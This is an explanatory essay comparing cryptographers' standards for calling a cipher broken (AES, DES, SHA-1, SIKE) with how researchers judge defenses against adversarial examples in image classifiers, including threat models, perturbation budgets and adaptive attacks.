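# Cryptanalysis as a Model for Judging Adversarial Defenses in Machine Learning

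## Background on ciphers, adversarial examples and attacks

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers and other cryptographic schemes. Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs crafted to make a trained model go wrong, and of models that might withstand them. Cryptographers spent decades working out when a cipher deserves trust, and their conventions are strict. They consider a cipher broken once anyone finds an attack that takes less work than trying every key, even if the attack is impractical to run, in which case it is called a certificational attack. They assume that the attacker knows the design, and they expect the designer to earn the trust of others. Researchers who test machine learning models against hostile inputs have adopted some of these conventions. Whether the conventions suit machine learning depends on what a cipher and a trained model are, and what it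 means to attack each.

### Ciphers, keys and brute force

A cipher turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. Encryption and decryption both depend on a secret value, the key. The textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023) describes a private-key encryption scheme as three algorithms. The first picks a key at random, the second uses the key to turn a plaintext into a ciphertext, and the third uses the key to recover the plaintext. Sender and receiver share the key, and the attacker starts without it.

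Much of cryptanalysis concerns block ciphers, which encrypt data in pieces of a fixed length. The best known is AES, a standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (NIST, 2001) defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks, from which the key selects one. A permutation never maps two different plaintext blocks to the same ciphertext block, so decryption always has a unique answer. An AES block has 128 bits, and an AES key has 128, 192 or 256.

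AES encrypts each block of data in rounds. In a typical round, the cipher replaces each byte of the block with another according to a fixed table, shifts the rows of a four-by-four grid of bytes, mixes the columns of that grid, and combines the result with a round key derived from the main key. The cipher runs 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key. A single round offers little protection, and the strength comes from repetition. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026), a set of code-breaking tasks for language models, gives the best known attacks on shortened versions of AES. Breaking five rounds takes roughly $2^{16}$ steps, which is trivial for any computer. Six rounds take about $2^{40}$ steps, and seven take about $2^{100}$, far more than anyone can carry out. Security grows unevenly with each round, and cryptanalysts learn a good deal about a full cipher by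 finding where the difficulty of an attack jumps.

An attacker can in principle break any cipher of this kind by trying every key, which is called brute force or exhaustive key search. Given one block of plaintext and its ciphertext, she encrypts the plaintext under each key in turn until the result matches the ciphertext. A wrong key can match by accident, so she checks any match against a second pair of blocks. A key of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, so the search takes at most $2^k$ trial encryptions and about half that on average.

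Each bit added to a key doubles the work of trying every possible key. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, calculated how long this would take a computer that tests a million keys a second. He got 2,285 years for a 56-bit key, about 585,000 years for a 64-bit key, and $10^{25}$ years for a 128-bit key. The universe is around $10^{10}$ years old. His machine is slow by present standards, but one a billion times faster would still need about $10^{16}$ years for a 128-bit key, although it would get through the 56-bit keys in little more than a minute.

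A long key is therefore easy to have but guarantees little by itself. Schneier went on to point out that the cipher must also leave the attacker no better method than brute force, which is the hard part. Cryptographers express how hard a cipher is to break as a security level, or security strength. NIST defines this as a number, in bits, tied to the amount of work required to break the algorithm. It uses the values 80, 112, 128, 192 and 256, but no longer regards 80 as sufficient. A security level of $b$ bits means that breaking the algorithm takes on the order of $2^b$ operations. Unlike the key length, which anyone can read off the specification, the security level is a claim about every attack that anyone might devise, including those nobody has thought of yet.

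An "operation" also needs a definition, as do the other resources that an attack uses. Mouha (2021), in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, a survey for NIST of two decades of work on the cipher, explains the usual units. Time is measured in units of one AES encryption, data in pairs of plaintext and matching ciphertext that the attacker must obtain, and memory in 128-bit blocks. An attack can require large amounts of all three. One attack in the survey, on seven of the ten rounds of AES with a 128-bit key, takes $2^{99}$ units of time, $2^{97}$ of data and $2^{98}$ of memory.

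### What the attacker of a cipher can do

How an attacker can get the pairs in the data column depends on her access, and cryptographers classify attacks by the access they assume. With the least access, the attacker sees only ciphertext. In a known-plaintext attack, as Schneier defines it, she also has the plaintexts of several messages and wants either the key or a method for decrypting new messages encrypted with the same key. Such plaintexts are easy to get in practice because many files and messages begin with standard wording.

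A chosen-plaintext attack gives the attacker more power because she decides what the cipher encrypts. Mouha describes a device that proves its identity by encrypting whatever challenge it receives. An attacker who has the device for a while can feed it challenges and record the responses. If the cipher is good, these records don't help her answer a new challenge, and she can only guess the 128-bit response, with a $2^{-128}$ chance of being right.

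In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker submits ciphertexts and learns what they decrypt to. Schneier gives the example of a tamperproof box that decrypts automatically, where the attacker has to deduce the key without opening the box. A claim of security against a powerful attacker also covers weaker ones, because an attacker who can choose plaintexts could choose the same ones that a known-plaintext attacker happened to find. Designers therefore prefer to claim security against attackers with generous access, even where no real eavesdropper would have it.

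### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

On the machine learning side of the comparison is a trained model, and the standard example is an image classifier. It takes an image as a list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each pixel, and returns a label, usually with a degree of confidence. Its output depends on its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, which are set during training to make the labels correct on a large collection of examples.

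*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine learning system into an erroneous output. The most familiar one, from a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, is reproduced in lecture slides from the University of Washington (2019). A classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels, the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person still sees a panda.

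The attacker computes the faint pattern with the same tool used to train the model. Random noise of the same strength is much less likely to change the label. Training measures the model's error as a number, the loss, and uses its gradient (the direction in which it changes fastest) to adjust the weights until the loss is small. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels so that the loss grows. She may accept any wrong label or aim for a particular one. Carlini and colleagues mention malware detection, where the attacker wants only one kind of error, a malicious program that passes as benign.

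An attacker who could change the image without limit could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, so a claim of robustness comes with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, the capabilities are usually defined by a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which lets the attacker change the image $x$ into any $x'$ whose distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$. The budget is meant to be small enough that the change cannot alter what the picture shows, and so should not alter the label.

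The size of the budget depends on how one measures distance. The most common measure, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, counts only the largest single change, so every value in the image may move by up to $\epsilon$. A typical budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to go up or down by at most eight of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. Other measures add up the changes over the whole image, or count how many values the attacker has changed. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits poorly match real attackers, but defend the limits because they are exact, and a claim without an exact limit is hard to test.

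### Worst-case loss and robust accuracy

With a budget in place, one can write down what robustness means. Carlini and colleagues give the worst-case loss as one common definition:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a natural input, such as an unaltered photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. These pairs are drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{X}$. $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between two inputs, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $x'$ is any altered input within that budget. The model is $f$, so $f(x')$ is its output on the altered input, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the output departs from $y$. The $\max$ takes the highest loss that any allowed $x'$ can cause for each $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages these losses over all the natural inputs. The formula therefore describes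 an opponent who chooses the worst alteration for each randomly drawn input. Without the $\max$, it would give the average loss that ordinary testing estimates.

Published results more often give a percentage. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs on which some permitted change causes an error. The remaining share is the model's true robust accuracy. To measure it, researchers attack every image in a test set and count the labels that are still correct. *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2019) shows that, on the surface, this differs little from an ordinary test. The only change in its sample code is that the program evaluates the model on the output of an attack instead of the original test images.

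The maximum is hard to compute. An average can be estimated from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but no sample of altered images reveals the worst one, and there are too many to check them all. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a popular test set of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels and consists of 3,072 values. A budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 settings for each value, which makes about $10^{3780}$ permitted images, compared with about $10^{38}$ possible 128-bit keys. Instead of checking every image, an attack follows the gradient from one or more starting points and returns the worst image it finds along the way.

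A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true one, and establishing a lower bound requires a proof. If an attack finds an altered image that the model gets wrong, a damaging change exists for that image, but if it finds nothing, such a change may still exist and a different attack might find it. For example, suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered test images correctly. An attack succeeds on 300 of the 950, so the researchers report a robust accuracy of 65%. A year later, a better attack succeeds on 400 more, and the figure drops to 25%. The model has not changed, so its true robust accuracy was never above 25% and may be lower. Additional attacks can never raise the measured figure, provided that each image counts as lost once any attack has succeeded on it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

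### Defenses and adaptive attacks

A defense is a model, or a component added to a model, that is claimed to resist adversarial examples. Carlini requires a defense to be accurate on ordinary test data and to resist attack. The accuracy requirement rules out trivial defenses, such as a model that labels every image a dog, whose answer no attacker can change.

One defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and add the altered images, with the correct labels, to the training data. Thermometer encoding, another of Carlini's examples, changes the input format. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ten digits that fills up like a thermometer, so that 0.13 becomes two ones followed by eight zeros, and 0.97 becomes ten ones. This was meant to make the model respond less smoothly to small changes. But it also makes the defense harder to test.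 As a pixel value rises slightly, the digits mostly stay the same and then jump, so a gradient computed through them is zero almost everywhere. A standard attack needs that gradient to find damaging images, so it fails whether or not they exist.

An attacker who knows about the encoding can compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of it, then check the resulting images against the real model. This is an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defense under test. Evans's keynote talk *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018) describes another case, from his own group's work. The defense was a detector that compared the model's output on an image with its outputs on simplified copies, for instance with fewer shades of grey, and raised an alarm if they differed too much. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.2% of adversarial examples made by what Evans calls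 an oblivious attacker, who knows the model but not the detector, with false alarms on fewer than 4% of legitimate images. An adaptive attacker, who knows both, searches for an image that is misclassified, close to the original and also does not set off the alarm. She succeeded in between 1% and 68% of cases, depending on the label she aimed for and the size of the permitted change.

### Why researchers compare the two fields

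Designers of ciphers and designers of adversarial defenses both claim that no attacker within a stated class can succeed. Carlini and colleagues call this a negative goal, since it concerns the absence of something, and testing is poorly suited to establishing it. They give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker who deliberately looks for the failure may find it immediately. Neither field can list all possible attacks, only those that have failed so far. Several people with a background in computer security have drawn the comparison for this reason, including Evans in his 2018 keynote, Carlini in a 2019 talk, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020).

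Cryptographers developed their conventions because they had to work with claims they could not test exhaustively. Anyone applying these conventions to trained models has to establish what counts as a break, what the attacker knows, who has to prove what, how others check an announced break, and what supports a security claim that nobody has yet refuted.

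## When a cipher counts as broken

In everyday speech, a cipher is broken once somebody can read messages without the key. Academic cryptographers require only an attack that takes less work than brute force. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Schneier counts an attack that takes $2^{110}$ encryptions as a break when brute force takes $2^{128}$.

Such an attack reduces the work by a factor of $2^{18}$, about 260,000, but is still useless to an eavesdropper. A computer that tests $10^{15}$ keys a second, a billion times the speed of the one in Schneier's 1996 calculation, would take about 40 billion years to do $2^{110}$ encryptions. His definition also covers attacks that need $2^{56}$ blocks of known or chosen plaintext, which for AES is more than a million terabytes encrypted under a single key. He calls such a break a "certificational weakness", meaning evidence that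 the cipher doesn't perform as advertised.

### What a certificational attack is

Suppose the designers of a cipher claim a security level of $b$ bits. If they don't specify a level, readers assume $b$ is the key length. An attack is certificational if it works on the full cipher in fewer than $2^b$ operations, using no more access than the attacker has under the claim, but needs more time, data or memory than anyone can supply.

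The comparison with $2^b$ has to account for the attack's probability of success. A brute-force search of 128-bit keys that stops after $2^{110}$ trials finds the key with probability only $2^{-18}$. An attack that takes as much work beats brute force only if it succeeds more often than that.

A practical attack is one that somebody can afford to run. Because computing gets cheaper, a certificational attack can become practical without anyone improving it. The comparison with $2^b$ doesn't depend on prices, which is much of its appeal.

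Cryptanalysts also attack weakened versions of a cipher, usually ones with fewer rounds. Such an attack may run on a laptop and still not disprove the designers' claim, which is about the full cipher. Schneier notes that most breaks begin as attacks on reduced versions and reach the full cipher later, sometimes years later, so a reduced-round attack is often publishable on its own.

Flaws in an implementation don't count against the cipher. *Risks of Relying on Cryptography* (Schneier, 1999) collects examples. Attackers have recovered keys from smart cards by measuring how long the card takes to compute or how much power it draws. Others have exploited faulty random number generators, which produced far fewer different keys than they should have. These attacks are often practical, and when Schneier once told an employee of the US National Security Agency that a trick of this sort was cheating,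 the man looked at him as if he had "just arrived from Neptune". But a cipher can be unbroken while a system that uses it is unsafe, and AES would remain unbroken even if every device that runs it leaked its key.

### The argument for the norm

It isn't obvious why anyone should care about an attack that nobody can run. The usual reasoning has five premises:

1. The designers claimed that no attack on the cipher takes less work than brute force.
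2. Somebody has found an attack that does.
3. Attacks get cheaper with time.
4. A standard stays in use for decades, and replacing it takes years.
5. A sound alternative is available at little cost.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the claim is false, whether or not the attack is practical or anyone uses the cipher. The result does depend on what the designers claimed. If they had claimed only 100 bits of security for a cipher with a 128-bit key, an attack requiring $2^{110}$ operations would not contradict them.

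Premises 3 to 5 support a further conclusion, that people should stop using the cipher. This is a judgement about risk, and it can be wrong even when the claim is plainly false. The false claim is itself some reason for distrust, since designers who overlooked one attack may have overlooked a better one, but how much that matters depends on those three premises.

A weak form of premise 3 is trivially true, because a published attack stays published and so the best known attack can never become less effective. But dropping a cipher is justified only if we expect the attack to become practical while people still depend on the cipher, which is an empirical prediction that could be wrong.

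On premise 4, Fluri and colleagues point out that manufacturers build cryptographic standards into hardware, protocols and firmware, which take years to migrate. A break affects every system that uses the standard at once. It can also expose old messages, because an eavesdropper can record ciphertext today and decrypt it once a better attack exists. Communications of the ACM reports that criminals already hoard encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it with quantum computers.

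Premise 5 is most likely to hold before anyone has adopted the cipher. In a NIST competition, for instance, the judges can drop one candidate and keep the rest. The premise becomes doubtful once billions of devices rely on the cipher. Whether it holds for trained models is a separate question.

### DES and SHA-1

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US standard before AES, has 16 rounds and a 56-bit key, so brute force takes at most $2^{56}$ trial encryptions. In the early 1990s Biham and Shamir found a faster attack on the full cipher, after an earlier version had worked only up to 15 rounds. Their method, differential cryptanalysis, uses many pairs of plaintexts that differ in a fixed pattern of bits. Some patterns lead to particular differences late in the cipher more often than they would by chance, and the attacker looks for the last-round key that best explains the ciphertexts. The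 analysis takes about $2^{37}$ steps, but the attacker first needs $2^{47}$ plaintexts of her choice encrypted under the secret key, or about a petabyte of data.

Matsui published a different method, linear cryptanalysis, in 1993. He found equations between bits of the plaintext, the ciphertext and the key that hold slightly more or less often than half the time. With enough pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, an attacker can infer bits of the key from this imbalance. The attacker no longer had to choose the plaintexts. The attack needed $2^{47}$ pairs at first. A year later Matsui reduced this to $2^{43}$ and recovered a key in 50 days using twelve workstations.

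Matsui could generate the plaintexts and ciphertexts himself, but a real attacker would have had to collect some 140 terabytes of matching pairs from the victim. By 1998, a purpose-built machine costing about $250,000 could find a DES key in days by brute force, with hardly any data. DES became unsafe because its key was short, and attacks like Matsui's had little to do with it. Those attacks became more efficient for only a few years. Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger wrote in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (2011) that nobody had made a major advance on DES since Matsui's 1993 paper.

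SHA-1 fits the argument much better. It is a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short value, here 160 bits, without a key. A digital signature is applied to a document's hash instead of the whole document. If an attacker can find two documents with the same hash, called a collision, a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the other. A brute-force attacker hashes messages until two hashes match. This takes about $2^{80}$ attempts rather than $2^{160}$, because the number of pairs that might match grows with the square of the number of messages.

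A scheme can lose one of its security properties and keep the others. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005), in *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1*, described an attack that finds collisions in fewer than $2^{69}$ hash operations, about 2,000 times fewer than brute force. They couldn't run it, but they tested the method on a version with 58 of the 80 steps and found real collisions in fewer than $2^{33}$ operations. Schneier announced the result in *SHA-1 Broken*, a post on Schneier on Security. He considered SHA-1 finished for digital signatures, but said the attack didn't affect uses such as HMAC, a way of authenticating messages with a secret key, where collisions don't matter.

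Over the following years, researchers computed collisions for versions of SHA-1 with more and more steps. A collision took $2^{35}$ calls to the function for 64 steps, $2^{44}$ for 70 steps, and $2^{57.7}$ for 75 steps. In 2013 Stevens estimated that a collision for the full version would take $2^{61}$ calls. The first public one came in January 2017. In *The first collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) estimated that it took $2^{63.1}$ calls, or roughly 6,500 years on one processor core plus 100 years on one graphics processor. They used the collision to make two PDF files with the same hash but different visible contents.

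The attack took about four times as much computation as estimated in 2013. The estimate had left out the efficiency the team lost by using graphics processors and spreading the work over several data centres, and the second half of the collision was harder to construct than the literature had suggested. Estimates for attacks that nobody has run can be too high or too low, so an estimated gain of a factor of two or three deserves some suspicion.

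Replacing SHA-1 took about as long as we would expect from premise 4. NIST deprecated the function in 2011, six years after the theoretical attack and six years before the collision. Much of the industry kept using it after that, largely because an actual collision seemed impractical, according to Stevens and colleagues. In 2017 people still used it to sign documents and software, and up to 10% of credit card payment systems relied on certificates signed with it. Anyone who took the 2005 result as a signal to switch had almost twelve years to move to an alternative, the related SHA-2 family, before the collision.

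MD5, an older hash function of the same family, gives another reason not to wait for a public demonstration. In 2012 analysts discovered Flame, espionage malware that spread through Windows Update with a forged signature. Stevens and colleagues report that its makers, whom others have linked to nation states, forged the signature with a collision attack on MD5 that was secret at the time. The most efficient published attack therefore gives only an upper limit on the computation the best attacker needs.

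### The biclique attack on AES

In 2011, more than a decade after NIST chose AES, Bogdanov and colleagues published the first attack on the full cipher that beat brute force under a single unknown key. For AES with a 128-bit key, the attack takes about $2^{126}$ encryptions.

The attack divides the $2^{128}$ keys into $2^{112}$ groups of $2^{16}$ keys that differ in only a few places. For each group, the attacker builds a structure called a biclique, which connects $2^8$ ciphertexts with $2^8$ intermediate states, taken just before the last three rounds, so that every key in the group leads from one of the states to one of the ciphertexts. The attacker then obtains the decryptions of those ciphertexts. For each key, she checks whether the first seven rounds lead from the corresponding plaintext to the corresponding state, by computing forwards from the plaintext and backwards from the state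 and comparing a single byte in the middle.

The attacker saves work in this check. Since the keys in a group are so similar, most of the computation is the same from one key to the next, and she stores it and recomputes only the parts that change. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the cost by counting byte substitutions, the most expensive operation in AES. A full encryption needs the equivalent of 12.5 layers of them, and the recomputation for one key needs 3.4375, or 27.5% as much. For the $2^{16}$ keys in a group this comes to $2^{14.14}$ encryptions. With the cost of preparing the group and of checking accidental matches, the total is

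$$2^{112}\left(2^8 + 2^{14.14} + 2^8\right) \approx 2^{126.18}.$$

The attack therefore still tries every key, but it is 3.5 times faster than brute force because it does less work for each one. It takes $2^{189.7}$ encryptions for 192-bit keys and $2^{254.4}$ for 256-bit keys, which makes it about 4.8 and 3 times faster than brute force. It needs little memory, but the 128-bit version uses up to $2^{88}$ chosen ciphertexts, or about $5 \times 10^{27}$ bytes.

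By the strict definition, this attack breaks AES. A second title on the slides for the 2011 talk suggested renaming AES-128 to AES-126. But Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that the attack doesn't threaten the practical use of AES in any way, and nobody dropped AES because of it.

The argument for the norm explains why. Premises 1 and 2 hold, so the claim that nothing beats brute force is false. Premise 3 is weak here, because the attacker still has to do some work for every key. She can reduce that work, but she would need a way to rule out huge numbers of keys without looking at them to get from $2^{126}$ to something practical, and this method doesn't offer one. Premise 5 fails because AES is used worldwide, and a replacement would be expensive and would probably have had less scrutiny.

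An earlier attack improved on brute force by far more and caused just as little alarm. Biryukov and Khovratovich (2009), in *Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256*, recovered a 256-bit AES key with $2^{99.5}$ time and data, compared with $2^{256}$ for brute force. But the attacker needs data encrypted under several keys whose relationship she has chosen. Users who pick their keys at random don't produce this data, and according to Bogdanov and colleagues, cryptographers didn't regard such attacks as a threat to AES in use. The attack refutes a stronger security claim than most users need, namely that AES is secure even when keys are related.

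### Security margins

Cryptographers judge how far a cipher is from a serious break by how many of its rounds they can attack. The remaining rounds are the security margin. For AES with a 128-bit key, the best known attack takes about $2^{40}$ steps on six of the ten rounds but about $2^{100}$ on seven, so no known attack is practical beyond six rounds.

Fluri and colleagues list similar figures for other ciphers. For each cipher, they took the version with the most rounds for which a known attack beats brute force but still requires too much computation to run. The last column gives the share of the full cipher's rounds that the attack does not reach.

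| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Time of the attack | Rounds left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES (128-bit key) | 7 of 10 | $2^{99}$ | 30% |
| ChaCha | 7 of 20 | $2^{148.2}$ | 65% |
| Katan-32 | 124 of 254 | $2^{76}$ | 51% |
| Present-80 | 29 of 31 | $2^{78.87}$ | 6% |
| Simon-32/64 | 23 of 32 | $2^{61.84}$ | 28% |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 of 22 | $2^{60.58}$ | 36% |
| Skinny-64/64 | 17 of 32 | $2^{61.8}$ | 47% |

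The AES margin of three rounds leaves out the biclique attack, which covers all ten. Under the strict definition of a break, AES would have no margin. In practice, cryptographers ignore attacks that barely beat brute force when they count rounds, even though they call such attacks breaks. An engineer who cares only about attacks that somebody could run would count four spare rounds.

A margin is more reassuring if it has not been shrinking. Bogdanov and colleagues noted in 2011 that the best attacks on AES-128, apart from their own, had covered seven rounds for ten years and had only become somewhat more efficient. Fifteen years later the figure is still seven. But a margin can also disappear quickly, as SHA-1's did in 2005. Before that year's attack, the best attacks were estimated to reach 53 of the 80 steps, with a complexity of about $2^{48}$. That left about a third of the steps, a slightly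 larger share than AES-128 has left now, and according to Wang and colleagues the full version seemed out of reach of existing techniques. They then covered the remaining 27 steps in one paper by dropping conditions that earlier attacks had imposed on the search.

A reduced-round attack can also exaggerate the danger. Fluri and colleagues warn that it may rely on techniques that don't carry over to the full cipher. Difficulty also grows so unevenly from round to round that nobody can infer from a $2^{99}$ attack on seven rounds how hard it would be to break eight. The margin roughly indicates how much progress attackers still need to make, and it is most informative for a cipher that many people have long tried to break.

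### Whether such attacks deserve the word "break"

Some cryptographers object to calling something like the biclique attack a break, mainly because of the baseline it is compared with. Brute force doesn't have to mean $2^{128}$ complete encryptions, because a sensible programmer would also share work between similar keys. If the biclique attack is only a tidy way of doing that, it should be compared with the best possible exhaustive search, and its advantage shrinks. The method also works on nearly every cipher, so it doesn't reveal much about AES. Cryptanalysts soon applied it to many other ciphers, and Bogdanov and colleagues themselves expected very small bicliques to exist in a cipher regardless of its number of rounds.

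Bogdanov, Kavun and colleagues, a group that included two of the attack's inventors, replied in *Better than Brute-Force*. They designed circuits for both a biclique attack on AES-128 and an optimized brute-force search, to make the comparison fair. The attack's advantage was smaller on ordinary Intel processors, where it ran 17% faster than plain brute force, while optimized brute force ran 3% faster than plain. These processors have built-in instructions that each carry out a whole round of AES, which favours plain brute force. The biclique attack does seem to gain something beyond careful programming, but the gain depends on the machine and can be far less than the theoretical factor of 3.5.

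Another objection to the attack is that it needs an enormous amount of data. In *Bicliques with Minimal Data and Time Complexity for AES*, Bogdanov, Chang and colleagues (2014) accept that this raises doubts about whether anyone could ever carry it out. They give a version for AES-128 that needs only two known plaintexts and takes $2^{126.67}$ encryptions. This version is about 2.5 times faster than brute force, compared with 3.5 times for the original, but it removes the objection about data for AES-128.

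It still applies to other attacks. Present, one of the ciphers in the table, encrypts 64-bit blocks, so there are only $2^{64}$ possible blocks. The attack on 29 of its rounds needs $2^{63.93}$ of them, about 95%. An attacker who already has the ciphertexts for that many blocks can decrypt almost any message by looking it up, so finding the key would help little.

An attacker can save time by buying more computers, but the data, meaning the plaintexts and ciphertexts, has to come from the victim, who can prevent the attack by changing keys often enough. Schneier's 1999 article quotes the common view that, in most operational situations, the published attacks on DES are no better than brute force. He rejects the complacency this encourages, but his counterexamples all bypass the cipher, and he doesn't dispute the observation about DES.

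Memory is easier to account for, because we can treat storing a block as equivalent to some number of encryptions. The attack on seven rounds of AES takes $2^{99}$ encryptions and $2^{98}$ blocks of memory, while brute force takes $2^{128}$ encryptions and almost no memory. The attack therefore requires less in total unless storing one block is equivalent to more than about $2^{30}$, or a billion, encryptions. No plausible figure is that high, so the attack beats brute force, although nobody could build a memory of $2^{98}$ blocks.

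The strict definition's clear advantage over any looser one is that it doesn't require forecasting what attackers will be able to afford. Such forecasts have been poor. In 2012 Schneier estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost around $700,000 in 2015. In 2015, researchers with a faster implementation put the figure between $75,000 and $120,000. If a standard had counted only affordable attacks as breaks, its cost estimate would have needed revising by a factor of about six or more within three years.

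The word "break" alone gives users almost no guidance about what to do. Critics of the biclique attack are right that people can keep using AES, and the attack's inventors agree. Whether the attack refutes the AES designers' security claim is still disputed, and the answer depends on what the designers claimed. The attack refutes a claim that no attack beats $2^{128}$ full encryptions by even a small factor, but it barely weakens a claim of security on the order of $2^{128}$, which is how NIST defines a security level of 128 bits.

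### SIKE and breaks without warning

The norm is most useful when a theoretical attack comes before a practical one and leaves time to act. There was no such interval with SIKE, a scheme designed to let two parties agree on a secret key over an open line and to withstand quantum computers. It builds on SIDH, a protocol from 2011 in which each party takes a secret path between elliptic curves, a kind of algebraic object, and publishes where the path ends. On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's process for choosing quantum-resistant standards. On 22 July, Castryck and Decru told the SIKE team that they had broken the scheme, and they posted the attack on 30 July.

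The attack was practical from the first day. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru recovered a key for the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. The largest version, meant for NIST's highest security level, took 20 hours and 37 minutes. The best previous general attack on SIDH took on the order of $\sqrt[4]{p}$ steps on an ordinary computer, where $p$ is a large prime that sets the scheme's size. This is about $2^{108}$ steps for the smallest version of SIKE. Sutherland (2022) began *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* by stressing that the attack was not theoretical, and noted that it took under five minutes to solve a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

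Each party in SIDH publishes the end of its secret path and also where the path takes certain points on the starting curve. The other party needs this extra information to compute the shared key. Castryck and Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997 to turn it into a test. The attacker guesses the first step or two of the secret path and uses the test to check the guess. If the guess is right, she moves on to the next part, and so recovers the secret key digit by digit.

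The test is so damaging because it lets the attacker guess the key in parts. The key in the largest version has 239 digits in base 3, so there are $3^{239}$ possible keys, but with the test most digits take only a few guesses each. The attacker has to guess the first six digits together, which took about 14 of the 20 hours.

In a talk on the SIKE attack, Castryck and Decru (2023) listed two earlier results that had exposed weaknesses in related schemes. One broke variants of SIDH in which the two parties' secrets differed greatly in size. The other worked against plain SIDH if a party reused a key, a problem that SIKE's designers had dealt with. These results resembled attacks on a reduced cipher, since they applied to relatives of SIKE but did not break SIKE itself. Moody, a NIST official, told Inside Quantum Technology that "we didn't see any cracks" in the scheme's defenses before the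 new paper.

The decision to abandon SIKE did not depend on the certificational norm. The SIKE team now states on NIST's website that SIKE and SIDH are insecure and should not be used, and in March 2025 NIST selected another candidate, HQC, for standardization. Dropping SIKE caused little disruption because it had not yet become a standard. If the same attack had come ten years after adoption, users would have had to replace SIKE while anyone with a laptop could recover their keys. A cipher with no known certificational attack may therefore withstand attack, or it may be that nobody has yet noticed the relevant theorem. Years of failed attempts by capable people make the first more likely, but SIDH had been public for eleven years when it was broken.

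## When a machine learning defense counts as broken

Designers of adversarial defenses claim that attacks seldom succeed, and they usually give a number, such as 60% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Cipher designers instead claim that every attack requires a large amount of computation. Since computation hardly figures in claims about defenses, we can't simply reuse the cryptographers' definition of a break. We have to decide which attacks count against the claim about a defense and what result they need to beat.

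### Staying inside the threat model

Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defense only if it respects the threat model that the designers stated. Suppose the designers claim robustness to changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1.5, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes and so measures the change to the whole image. Someone then fools the model with changes that move no single value by more than 0.1. On an image with 3,072 values, moving every value by 0.1 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 5.5, far more than the designers allowed. Such an attack doesn't break the defense, because the designers never claimed robustness to it, but the result is still useful because it suggests that the defense has limited value in practice.

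Cryptographers treated the related-key attack on AES similarly, as a refutation of one particular claim about related keys. Under the same rule, designers can't dismiss an attack as unfair if it stays within the limits they set.

A designer may limit how far the attacker can change an image, but not how long the attacker searches. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reject artificial limits on computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand attack steps. They argue that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. Carlini and colleagues add that hardly any realistic attacker can compute 100 steps but not 1,000. In cryptography, by contrast, a security level measures how much work an attack takes.

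### Why brute force is no baseline

With at most 17 settings for each of its 3,072 values at a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 image has no more than

$$17^{3072} = 2^{3072 \times \log_2 17} \approx 2^{12557}$$

permitted versions. According to Carlini and colleagues, ordinary gradient attacks at this budget generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. Attacks that don't use gradients can need more than 100,000 queries, and in a few cases researchers have needed a million gradient steps. A million is about $2^{20}$. If an attack only had to be faster than brute force, every successful attack on every image classifier would be a break, even one that fooled an excellent model on a single image.

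Brute force also has a different purpose here. Searching all the keys of a cipher always finds the right one eventually, but searching all the permitted versions of an image may find nothing, because perhaps none of them fools the model. Repeating this search for every test image would give the exact robust accuracy, which is what researchers want to know. They can't run it, and they are unlikely to find a general shortcut. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

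Researchers use a small random search to check their own attacks. Athalye and colleagues recommend trying at least 100,000 random points within the allowed perturbation. If any of these points fools the model on an input where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is faulty.

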